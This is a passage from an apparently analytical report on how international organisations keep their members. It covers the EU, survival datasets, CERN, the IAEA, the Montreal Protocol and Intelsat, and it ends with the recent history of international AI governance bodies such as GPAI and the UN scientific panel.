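Courts make disobedience harder for governments that don't intend to leave. In 2018 Poland's government tried to replace much of its supreme court by lowering the judges' retirement age. The other governments could impose formal sanctions only if they agreed unanimously, and Poland and Hungary were ready to protect each other. The European Commission went to the European Court of Justice instead. In October the Court ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the next month Poland reversed it and reinstated the judges. However, this was one success in a longer dispute. Hooghe and Marks note that Poland and Hungary both followed single-market rules,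 where they had most to lose, while weakening independent courts and other checks on their power at home.

Britain's departure may also have discouraged other members from leaving. None has held a referendum on membership since, although some people predicted in 2016 that more countries would follow. Marine Le Pen in France and the Sweden Democrats dropped their calls to leave within a few years. Trust in the Union rose from 33% in spring 2016 to 42% a year later. In Ireland, the member most exposed to the disruption from Britain's exit, 86% call membership a good thing, according to the European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey*.

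This all fits the idea that Britain's troubles lowered support for leaving, but doesn't prove it. The European economy was recovering in 2017 and fewer refugees were arriving, either of which could have raised trust. Le Pen also had reason to think that her plan to abandon the euro had driven away voters in that year's presidential election. The safest conclusion is that Britain's exit did not set off the wave of departures that many people feared.

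Many nationalist parties that stopped campaigning to leave the Union now try to weaken it from within. The harm a member would suffer by leaving can therefore keep it in the Union without making it cooperate.

### Where commitments broke

Members have broken some European commitments without leaving. In 2015 the governments adopted a plan to move 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other countries. They agreed on the first 40,000 without a contested vote, but Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against moving the other 120,000 and lost. Several governments then refused to carry out the plan. Hooghe and Marks point out that countries with few refugees had little to fear if the plan failed, whereas a collapse of the euro would have hurt everyone who used it. The plan also touched national identity directly, because it asked people to accept newcomers from different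 cultures, so the refusals are consistent with explanations based on either interests or identity.

The table compares this dispute with four other episodes. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Episode | Public attention | Cost of breaking the commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court expands its authority, up to 1998 | Low | High, because national courts apply its rulings | Members mostly complied |
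| France and Germany exceed the limit on budget deficits, 2003 | Moderate | Low | They avoided penalties when ministers suspended the procedure |
| Greek rescue terms, 2015 | Very high | Very high | Greece complied |
| Relocation of asylum seekers, 2015 | Very high | Low | Several members refused |
| British membership, 2016 | Very high | High, but many Leave voters doubted or accepted it | Britain left |

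In these five cases, how much a member would lose by breaking a commitment predicts the outcome better than public attention does. France and Germany escaped the deficit rules without a major public revolt, and Greece accepted its terms during one. Britain is the exception, because public attention led to a vote, and many voters cared more about self-government than about the losses from leaving. Five cases can't establish a rule, though, and the losses from a breach are easier to judge once the outcome is known.

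Without a shared identity, deep commitments seem safest while few voters are paying attention and members would lose a lot by leaving. They are at risk if voters start paying attention and feel little loyalty to the other members. They are also at risk if leaving becomes easier, even if voters never notice. The Union had decades to build up what members would lose by leaving. When Danish voters first rejected a treaty in 1992, firms and courts had been adapting to the common market for 34 years. A new institution may attract as little attention as the early Community did, but its members can usually leave and lose almost nothing.

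## Which international organisations die, fall dormant or last?

The European Union is a single, unusual case, and most joint institutions demand far less of their members. Several political scientists have collected data on dozens or hundreds of these institutions, so we can compare those that ended with those that lasted. In the broadest of these datasets, organisations with large and mixed memberships tended to last longer than those with a few similar members. One would expect the opposite if joint institutions depended on shared identity.

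### How often organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, about half of those within twenty years of their founding.

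That figure overstates how often cooperation ended. Successors took over from 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing one, much as the Global Partnership on AI joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 become inactive, so only about a fifth of the 561 ended without another organisation taking over. Some of those deaths are doubtful too, since the European Coal and Steel Community is on the list because its treaty expired. On the other hand, an inactive organisation counts as dead only after ten years, so one that stopped work in 2008 would still have been counted as alive in the 2015 data.

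Deaths of international organisations have clustered in certain decades. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

### Large and mixed memberships

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimated organisations' hazard, which is the risk that an organisation that still exists at a given time will end. In her model, each additional member state is associated with a risk about 3% lower (the coefficient is −0.032, and e^−0.032 ≈ 0.97). Twenty more members are associated with a risk about 47% lower.

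She suggests that large organisations have more money and staff, and that a global organisation can remain useful to some members when others are in crisis. By 2015, 28% of global organisations had died, compared with 41% of regional ones.

This is some evidence against the view that organisations need a shared identity to last, but it has three problems. First, she counted members at the end of an organisation's life or in the most recent data, and successful organisations attract members, so a large membership may be a result of success. Second, European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, but no regional difference is statistically significant once replaced and merged organisations count as survivors. Third, she concludes that organisations open to all states last longer, but the coefficients in her model suggest that restricted membership goes with a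 lower risk of ending. Nearly all regional organisations restrict their membership, so the model may not separate the effects of region and restricted membership well.

The First World War provides a better test, because she could compare organisations by their size before it began. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 had died by 1929. The survivors had averaged 14 members in 1914, and those that died only 7. Success during the war can't explain why the survivors were larger, but the location of the fighting might, since 9 of the 12 European organisations died and only 4 of the 25 global ones did. Survival also varied by type. Two of the 19 technical organisations died, as did 6 of the 10 economic ones and both security ones.

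Some of the surviving organisations barely functioned or had lost members. A conference on technical standards for railways lasted until 1938, but it had been practically deadlocked since 1914, and France and Germany were fighting for control of it. The commission that managed shipping on the Danube had its own ships and treasury and kept working, but after the First World War it no longer included Russia, Austria, Germany or Turkey.

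The Universal Postal Union survived two world wars in which its members fought one another, so its survival clearly didn't depend on a shared identity among them. But governments give up little by exchanging mail, which makes the union's long life weak evidence of commitment.

### Why staff numbers matter

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a smaller sample in more detail. They drew 150 organisations from a list of 534 to represent different regions and policy fields, adding a few prominent ones, such as the United Nations and NATO, if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 89 were alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organisation.

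Only a secretariat of more than 50 people was consistently associated with a lower risk of death. Only four organisations with large secretariats had died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The number of member states, war between members, falling incomes and clauses allowing states to withdraw made no significant difference.

Replacement followed a different pattern. Members were less likely to replace organisations that had elaborate institutions, such as ones that can settle disputes or enforce rules. They were more likely to replace an organisation when their votes in the UN General Assembly diverged.

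The table converts the main coefficients from both studies into changes in risk.

| Feature | Study | Type of ending | Coefficient | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more member state | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Any | −0.032 | 0.97 |
| Technical rather than economic mandate | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Any | −0.507 | 0.60 |
| Security rather than economic mandate | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Without a successor or merger | 0.581 | 1.79 |
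| More than 50 staff | Debre and Dijkstra | Death | −1.46 to −2.32 | 0.23 to 0.10 |
| Elaborate institutions | Debre and Dijkstra | Replacement | −1.58 to −1.71 | 0.21 to 0.18 |

A large secretariat goes with a 77–90% lower risk of death, but this figure probably overstates the difference. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the others had ended. They counted an organisation as small if the literature described it but gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some dead organisations may count as small because few people wrote about them. The prominent organisations added to the sample were all alive in 2014, which may also exaggerate the difference.

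Staff might still matter, because they can broker compromises between governments, find new work when the old task disappears, and look for money elsewhere. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other countries to give more. But if officials can keep an organisation alive after its members lose interest, its survival is better evidence of the staff's commitment than of the members'.

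### Organisations that meet but achieve little

A count of deaths also misses organisations that are alive only in name. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She classified each one every year in three steps:

1. She estimated how much its members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, a language or a colonial history.
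2. She subtracted this estimate from their actual trade.
3. She counted the organisation as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as expected, as a "zombie" if it was active but they traded less, and as dead if a standard yearbook omitted it or called it inactive.

Counting across years, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were dormant "zombies" and 10% were dead. Dormancy isn't always permanent, and even dead organisations can return, as the East African Community did.

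Gray argued that good staff with the freedom to act keep an organisation alive. She couldn't measure staff quality directly, so she used the attractiveness of the secretariat's city, based on the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult cities. The Caribbean Community's secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, where the supplement was 25% in 2007, and a report the organisation commissioned found that it struggled to fill senior posts. Gray measured autonomy on a scale from 0, for no institutions above the member states, to 5, for institutions that take the main decisions themselves. Organisations in more attractive cities and with more autonomy in practice were more likely to be alive.

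The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) doesn't fit this pattern well. It counts as alive even though its secretariat is in Jakarta, which also carried a 25% supplement, and it scored only 1 for autonomy. Its members may trade a lot for other reasons. The trade measure can also underrate organisations. A test based on trade alone would miss the main achievement of the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Gray's results held in further checks that allowed for such changes of mission.

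Her more recent framework avoids relying on trade. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past record. It then places the organisation in one of four states:

- **Life:** meetings and outputs continue or grow.
- **Stagnation:** the organisation keeps meeting but produces little.
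- **Change:** it takes on new kinds of work.
- **Decline or death:** meetings and outputs both fall for a sustained period.

The next step is to ask whether the organisation is stagnating because governments don't want it to act or because its staff lack the capacity, since more staff won't help if governments are unwilling. Stagnation can be useful, because a stagnant organisation keeps its legal powers and contacts at low cost. The body that ran the Marshall Plan had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s, but it kept meeting, and its members used it to negotiate the creation of the OECD. The framework is harder to apply to a new organisation because there is no earlier record for comparison.

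### Founders, identity and public opinion

In the results on staff and autonomy, a strong secretariat may be a sign of members' commitment rather than a cause of it. Governments that badly want to cooperate will pay for a large secretariat and let it work independently, while those that don't may set up a weak one in an inconvenient city. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about treaties.

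Gray replied that states would hardly rent a building and hire staff for an organisation they expected to fail. Guyana was also relatively prosperous when the Caribbean Community chose Georgetown, so its founders didn't pick a bad location on purpose. Her reply is good on location but less convincing on autonomy, because she measured the freedom that staff had in practice, which governments can reduce whenever their interest fades. Debre and Dijkstra left the question open and claimed only that an organisation's design and its survival are correlated.

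None of these datasets measures shared identity or public support. The nearest substitute is how similarly governments vote at the United Nations, but governments can vote alike without their peoples feeling any sympathy for one another. No surveys exist for most of the organisations, including those of the nineteenth century. The datasets also don't record whether members paid their dues or obeyed decisions that hurt them. They are therefore of little use for testing the weak form of the claim, which concerns only deep institutions.

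In a 2026 brief, Gray judges the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States to be the healthiest organisation in the Caribbean. Its members are a small group of similar islands, with a monetary union and common institutions that can draft legislation. The Association of Caribbean States, which has a larger and more varied membership, gave up on economic integration and survived by working on matters such as tourism, transport and disasters.

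This fits the weak form, since the similar members sustained a deep institution and the varied ones settled for a shallow one. But the smaller organisation also had a more powerful staff, and leaving a shared currency is costly. A few cases from one region can't show which of these factors mattered most.

### When members leave

States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* Their earlier research found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members and when other states had left. Nationalist politics did not predict withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also cite Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, who found that organisations with more authority lose members more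 often, which fits the idea that deeper institutions are harder to sustain.

One in six withdrawals was followed by the organisation's death, but the withdrawal may not have caused it. Using data from 1815 to 2014, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one state leaving generally did not change the organisation's risk of dying. The remaining members may agree more easily without that state. The risk rose as a larger share of members left, because the others had to carry more of the cost and gained less from staying. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it closed.

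More surprisingly, organisations tended to survive the departure of a regional hegemon, the dominant state in a region. Such a state may leave to force reforms, and many return after getting them. Threatening to leave can also work, as when the first Trump administration announced that the US would leave the Universal Postal Union but kept it in after members agreed to reforms. Exceptions include the commissions for the Elbe and Oder rivers, which their members abandoned after Germany left in 1936.

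Leaving can also hurt the state that leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise research which found that states that left economic organisations were less likely to conclude new trade agreements in the following year, and that other states were less willing to ratify treaties with states that had left treaties. These effects are probably small for a country that others can't easily avoid dealing with.

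On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including 31 United Nations bodies. The list included the UN climate convention and the IPCC. A separate US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect two weeks later. The WHO's other members had already agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and it had planned to cut its workforce by nearly a quarter. Argentina had announced that it would leave too. So far the WHO seems to be adapting to the loss of a member rather than nearing collapse, but the risk of collapse would grow if more members followed Argentina.

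Past withdrawals are an uncertain guide to the other cases. A state that leaves dozens of organisations at once may not be bargaining for reforms in each. These datasets also exclude organisations created by other organisations, which leaves out many of the UN bodies on the list. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that such offshoots died at a significantly higher rate in the 1980s and early 1990s. Any deaths may also take years to appear in the statistics. An organisation that ran out of money and stopped work in 2027 would still count as alive in 2036 if its members never formally dissolved it.

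## How do technical bodies such as CERN and the nuclear inspectorate keep their members?

The histories of individual organisations can sometimes explain why a government keeps paying dues it would like to stop paying, which survival statistics can't. CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the satellite organisation Intelsat each kept nearly all its members for decades, although few people felt loyal to any of them.

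### CERN and the machine no member could afford

After the Second World War, European physicists wanted particle accelerators like those the United States was building, but no European country could afford to compete alone. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* describes the laboratory's early history as an encounter between scientists looking for large equipment and statesmen looking for a joint project. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members.

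CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each member to pay in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years. The Council, where every member has a vote, may cap the largest shares and reduce the dues of a country in difficulty. CERN's scale for 2026 lists a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs in members' contributions. Germany owes 252 million, about three francs per resident, and Estonia 2 million. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert essays, former CERN director-general Christopher Llewellyn Smith writes that individual members' contributions have stayed roughly constant or fallen in real terms while the laboratory has grown enormously.

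The CERN Convention lets members leave, but those that do lose their claim on CERN's assets, because any surplus from closing it would go only to the states that were still members. A member that gives written notice leaves at the end of the following financial year. A state that joins late has to contribute towards equipment the others have already bought, so waiting doesn't save it that money. A member that owes more than two years' dues normally loses its vote, and two-thirds of the members can expel one that doesn't meet its obligations.

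CERN also tries to spread its purchases fairly among its members. Its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* explains that the laboratory divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 5% of the budget and wins 4% of the contracts scores 0.8, which counts as "poorly balanced". If a firm from a well-balanced country makes the lowest bid, the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries may match it, provided their bids were within 20% of it. This is a cheap side payment because CERN still pays the lowest price.

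Two members have left CERN, both after trouble over their dues. CERN's *Member states* records that Yugoslavia struggled to pay and gave formal notice on 29 September 1961, the first day the Convention allowed, exactly seven years after it took effect. Spain received discounts of 50%, 35% and 20% for 1964 to 1966, then asked for another 35% discount from 1967. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, the finance committee refused, and Spain left at the end of 1968. The refusal left CERN without Spain until 1983, but agreeing might have encouraged other members to ask for the same. Serbia, once part of Yugoslavia, joined in 2019.

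Britain came close to leaving CERN in the 1980s. A minister told parliament in 1985 that a review group had advised the government to stay beyond 1989 only if membership became significantly cheaper (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 November 1985 vol 87 cc3-4W*). CERN then agreed to an outside review of its management. Britain remained a member even though the reviewers, as Turney reported in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*, severely criticised the management and did not find savings that would persuade it to stay.

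The side benefits don't explain this decision well. STFC (2022), the British body that funds particle physics, valued a decade of free formal training at CERN at just over £4.9 million, while Britain owes 186 million francs for 2026 alone. The accelerators were probably a stronger reason to stay. No member could easily replace the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful accelerator. The East African Community also owned expensive equipment jointly, but Kenya could afford its own airline.

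CERN doesn't clearly show whether a body can keep its members without shared identity, because its founders wanted to reconcile countries that had recently been at war, and most of its members are neighbours. In 2022 the members raised their own dues to cover 500,000 francs that Ukraine, an associate member, could not pay, according to a resolution of the CERN Council. This was generous, but the sum was a very small part of the budget.

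### Inspection in exchange for technology

US President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as a bank of nuclear material for peaceful use, and American and Soviet officials held secret talks before it opened in 1957. The bank never worked as planned, and the agency became an inspectorate. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's founders suggested a similar agency for superintelligence in 2023. However, the IAEA depended on having something to trade.

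Countries that wanted nuclear material or reactors from abroad accepted inspections to reassure suppliers that they weren't making weapons. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty legally required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, helps provide that access by sending experts and equipment. Trevor Findlay, in Microsoft's collection, considers the inspections the most radical intrusion on national sovereignty governments have yet devised.

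The IAEA costs its members little money. It had 178 members in September 2023, and its regular budget was about $420 million in 2022–23, of which the United States pays up to a quarter. Its statute lets a member leave by written notice, without a waiting period, but leaving doesn't end a state's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Most members of the nuclear inspectorate have never tried to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of commitment. South Korea is a better test because in the mid-1970s it was secretly working towards a weapon and planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in 1976, after American officials threatened to hold up finance for a reactor and warned that the wider alliance was at risk. South Korea therefore gave way to threats from an ally, which the inspectorate could not have carried out itself.

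North Korea had less to lose by leaving the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to show them two suspected waste sites. On 10 June 1994 the agency's board suspended most technical aid, and three days later North Korea quit the agency. That October, the United States promised it two reactors and yearly shipments of fuel oil if it froze its plutonium programme. Agency inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, even though North Korea was no longer a member.

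The deal broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had served all but one day of this in 1993, when it began to withdraw and then stopped. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The agency detected the problem, so verification didn't fail. North Korea's leaders evidently valued a bomb more than the technical aid the board could withhold, and China opposed harsh sanctions. North Korea was like the member in the repeated game whose gain from a breach lasts indefinitely.

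North Korea has left the International Atomic Energy Agency, as have Honduras, Nicaragua and Cambodia, which later rejoined. Findlay counts only North Korea as having left. A country can also withhold cooperation while remaining a member, as Iran did in July 2025 after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites.

### Penalties and payments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut, and later to phase out, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the best known being the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed outside could have made money by selling CFCs to everyone else. The negotiators therefore banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, and the ban later covered some products that contained them. Each new member made the market outside smaller, so staying out became less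 attractive.

The trade ban was not enough to persuade China and India to join, since they had large home markets and expected to make many more refrigerators. They wanted money first. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund of $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also got ten extra years to comply. The members still finance the fund, and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024–26.

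Members of the Montreal Protocol may leave on a year's notice once they have been bound by its first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals for four years, but none has left. Russia came closest to abandoning its commitments when it said in 1995 that it could not stop producing the chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of them, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. It is hard to say whether the restrictions or the money persuaded Russia.

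Cheating is also unusually hard to hide, because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

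Downs and colleagues object that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This objection applies less to poorer members, which made their cuts after joining and with other countries' money.

### Votes in proportion to use at Intelsat

From 1965 Intelsat ran the first worldwide system of commercial communications satellites. Its members invested in the satellites and earned money from them. They expected to need about $200 million for the first few years. Each country's share of the investment depended on how much it expected to use the system, and determined its votes. Comsat, an American company set up under a 1962 law, started with a 61% share and managed the system.

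Europeans disliked American control of Intelsat, but they had no rockets that could launch comparable satellites. They got better terms in a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. It based shares on actual use and capped any member's vote at 40%, so countries other than the United States gained influence as their traffic grew. A member could leave on three months' notice and recover its capital. Those that stayed had to consult Intelsat before using a rival international system, to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm.

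France and West Germany were tempted to compete anyway. In the early 1970s they built two satellites, called Symphonie, but needed American rockets to launch them. The United States would launch them only if they weren't used commercially. The two countries accepted, which kept them from competing for a few years, but the condition also strengthened the case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

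The United States itself eventually weakened the arrangement when President Reagan approved competing private satellites in 1984. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took away traffic. In 2001 the members, by then more than 140, transferred the satellites to a private company and kept a small intergovernmental body to protect services for poorer countries. The members agreed to this change together, so it isn't a clear case of broken commitment, but it shows they no longer needed to own satellites jointly.

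### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for much deeper international control of nuclear technology to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous work, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working.

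The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. It also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the new authority, as Germans would outvote Danes in Weiler's example. It proposed banning and destroying the bombs first, but then the Americans would have had to give up their advantage before they could check what the Soviets were doing. Each side feared that the other would use the transition to gain a lead that no later punishment could reverse.

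The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin's nuclear programme was already well under way.

The IAEA later succeeded partly by requiring far less of the strongest states. It left mines and reactors under national control, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted five nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. The agency's board can report a violator by majority vote, but punishment depends on the Security Council, where all five have a veto. By the 1960s the Americans and Soviets also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

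### What the lasting bodies had in common

The table compares these bodies on five conditions that seem to have helped. The entries are judgments from the histories above.

| Body | Benefit it can withhold | How others see a breach | Help for members that lose out | Cost to members | Strong sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Accelerators and contracts | Unpaid dues | Lower dues, chances to match bids | Modest | No single one |
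| IAEA | Nuclear supplies and aid | Inspections | Technical aid | Little money, much access | United States, often with Soviet support |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade | Trade records and air samples | Fund and extra time | Moderate | United States and other rich members |
| Intelsat | Revenue and influence over the system | Rival satellites | Little, but shares followed use | Low, since investments earned money | United States, until the 1980s |
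| Baruch Plan | Technology that the Soviet Union was developing itself | Inspections that it rejected | Little for the loss of independence | Very high | United States, its main rival |

In the repeated game, the first four conditions correspond to a low payoff after a breach, quick detection, a high payoff for staying and a small immediate gain from cheating. A sponsor can pay for much of this, but CERN has lasted without a dominant sponsor, and Intelsat suffered when its sponsor lost interest. A strong sponsor is therefore probably more important for starting a body than for sustaining it.

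These conditions come mostly from well-known bodies that survived, while the earlier comparison looked at unions that failed, so both samples are skewed. The East African Community also met some of the conditions but failed. It gave the weaker economies too little help, and Kenya could manage without the shared equipment. Whether members stay probably depends on how large the benefits and payments are compared with the temptation to leave.

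### What happened when the public noticed

Low public attention gives politicians little to gain from attacking a technical body, but it can also make membership easier to cut from a budget. In May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed leaving CERN to spend the money on other projects. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reported that the country paid €16 million a year, about 2% of CERN's budget but 70% of Austria's funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences.

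A petition by physicists against Austria's withdrawal from CERN attracted over 20,000 signatures within a week and over 32,000 by the time the government changed course (Banks, 2009, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*). Eleven days after the withdrawal was proposed, Chancellor Werner Faymann said that his party's ministers would not vote to leave, which ended the plan because the cabinet had to be unanimous. Faymann may have had other reasons for overruling a minister from a rival party, but attention seems to have helped CERN, perhaps because its supporters cared a great deal and hardly anyone was campaigning against it.

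The Montreal Protocol was never as obscure as the other technical bodies. Many Americans had stopped buying CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed people in many countries. Governments could expect public approval for acting, and for most consumers little changed except the chemical in their refrigerators. The protocol is therefore weaker evidence that a body can keep its members without public support, at least in the rich countries that paid into its fund.

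Nuclear inspections have met more political resistance. In 2008 India's government sought an inspection agreement with the IAEA as part of a nuclear deal with the United States. Its left-wing allies saw the deal as a threat to India's independence and withdrew their support. The government then survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Political attention nearly stopped India from accepting an obligation that officials might otherwise have settled quietly.

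CERN may soon face more attention than it is used to, because it wants to build the Future Circular Collider, which would cost €16 billion, or roughly twelve years of its members' present contributions. The members aim to be ready to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Germany has questioned whether the project is affordable, and European governments face ageing populations and rising military spending, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026) reported. The Large Hadron Collider is due to close in the 2040s, and without a successor CERN would have much less to offer its members. The Convention lets a state opt out of a programme without leaving CERN. If Germany opted out of the collider, the other members would have to cover its share, about a fifth of the usual contributions, or settle for a cheaper machine.

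## How committed are governments to the international AI bodies that exist?

AI has no equivalent of CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The international AI bodies that governments have created since 2020 mostly require attendance, experts' time or an occasional report, so meeting these requirements is weak evidence of a member's commitment. The earliest of these bodies asked for very little money and still had trouble getting it.

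### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada wanted an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and France helped promote the idea. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) recounts that the United States at first stayed out but joined in time to be a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The body was going to be called the International Panel on AI, but it was renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC.

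The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started with 15 members. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran its working groups, and other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Funding was also awkward, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The partnership therefore never had a predictable budget, and its staff changed often.

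Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. GPAI produced few useful results. Meanwhile the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies that hosted GPAI's secretariat, published a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems. In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work, which OECD members fund through regular dues. GPAI had 29 members by then, and the merged body had 44.

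Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Split equally among GPAI's 29 members, that is about $170,000–240,000 each per year, which any of them could have afforded. The members had declared that they shared democratic values, so GPAI's history suggests that shared values don't guarantee even small payments. But the evidence is not strong, because nobody had asked the members for fixed dues, and there were real legal obstacles to paying the two centres. The members also kept the name and moved the work to a more stable organisation, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had lost interest.

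### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel has 40 experts, who assess existing research on the risks and benefits of AI and report once a year. Governments discuss policy at the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

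The consensus broke down in less than six months, when the Assembly met to appoint the experts in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links with a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

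The United States had nothing to comply with after this heavy defeat, so it doesn't show whether losers comply. The panel can't ask a government to change a law or open a laboratory. This also means it can carry on without American help as long as it relies on published research. It would have more difficulty if it wanted American companies' unpublished safety tests.

Governments can't withdraw from the panel, since its experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, but they can underfund the United Nations. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget at the end of 2025, and the secretary-general warned that it could run out of cash as early as July 2026 (United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026)). A country that owes at least two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. On the day the Assembly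 appointed the panel, it also noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back below that limit. Some small states evidently think a vote is worth paying for, though it covers all of the Assembly's work, not just AI.

### The divided vote of November 2026

In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, to approve a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*). Its 13 points left out military uses and affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI.

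The UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. On the UN's figures, only 43% of participating countries voted in favour. Supporters included Brazil, India and China (72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026)). The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

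The objections were mostly about procedure, as EconoTimes reports them:

- The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, thought it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun.
- Britain pointed to the lack of consensus.
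- Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.

Russia denied that the draft created duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in writing the rules for AI. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue.

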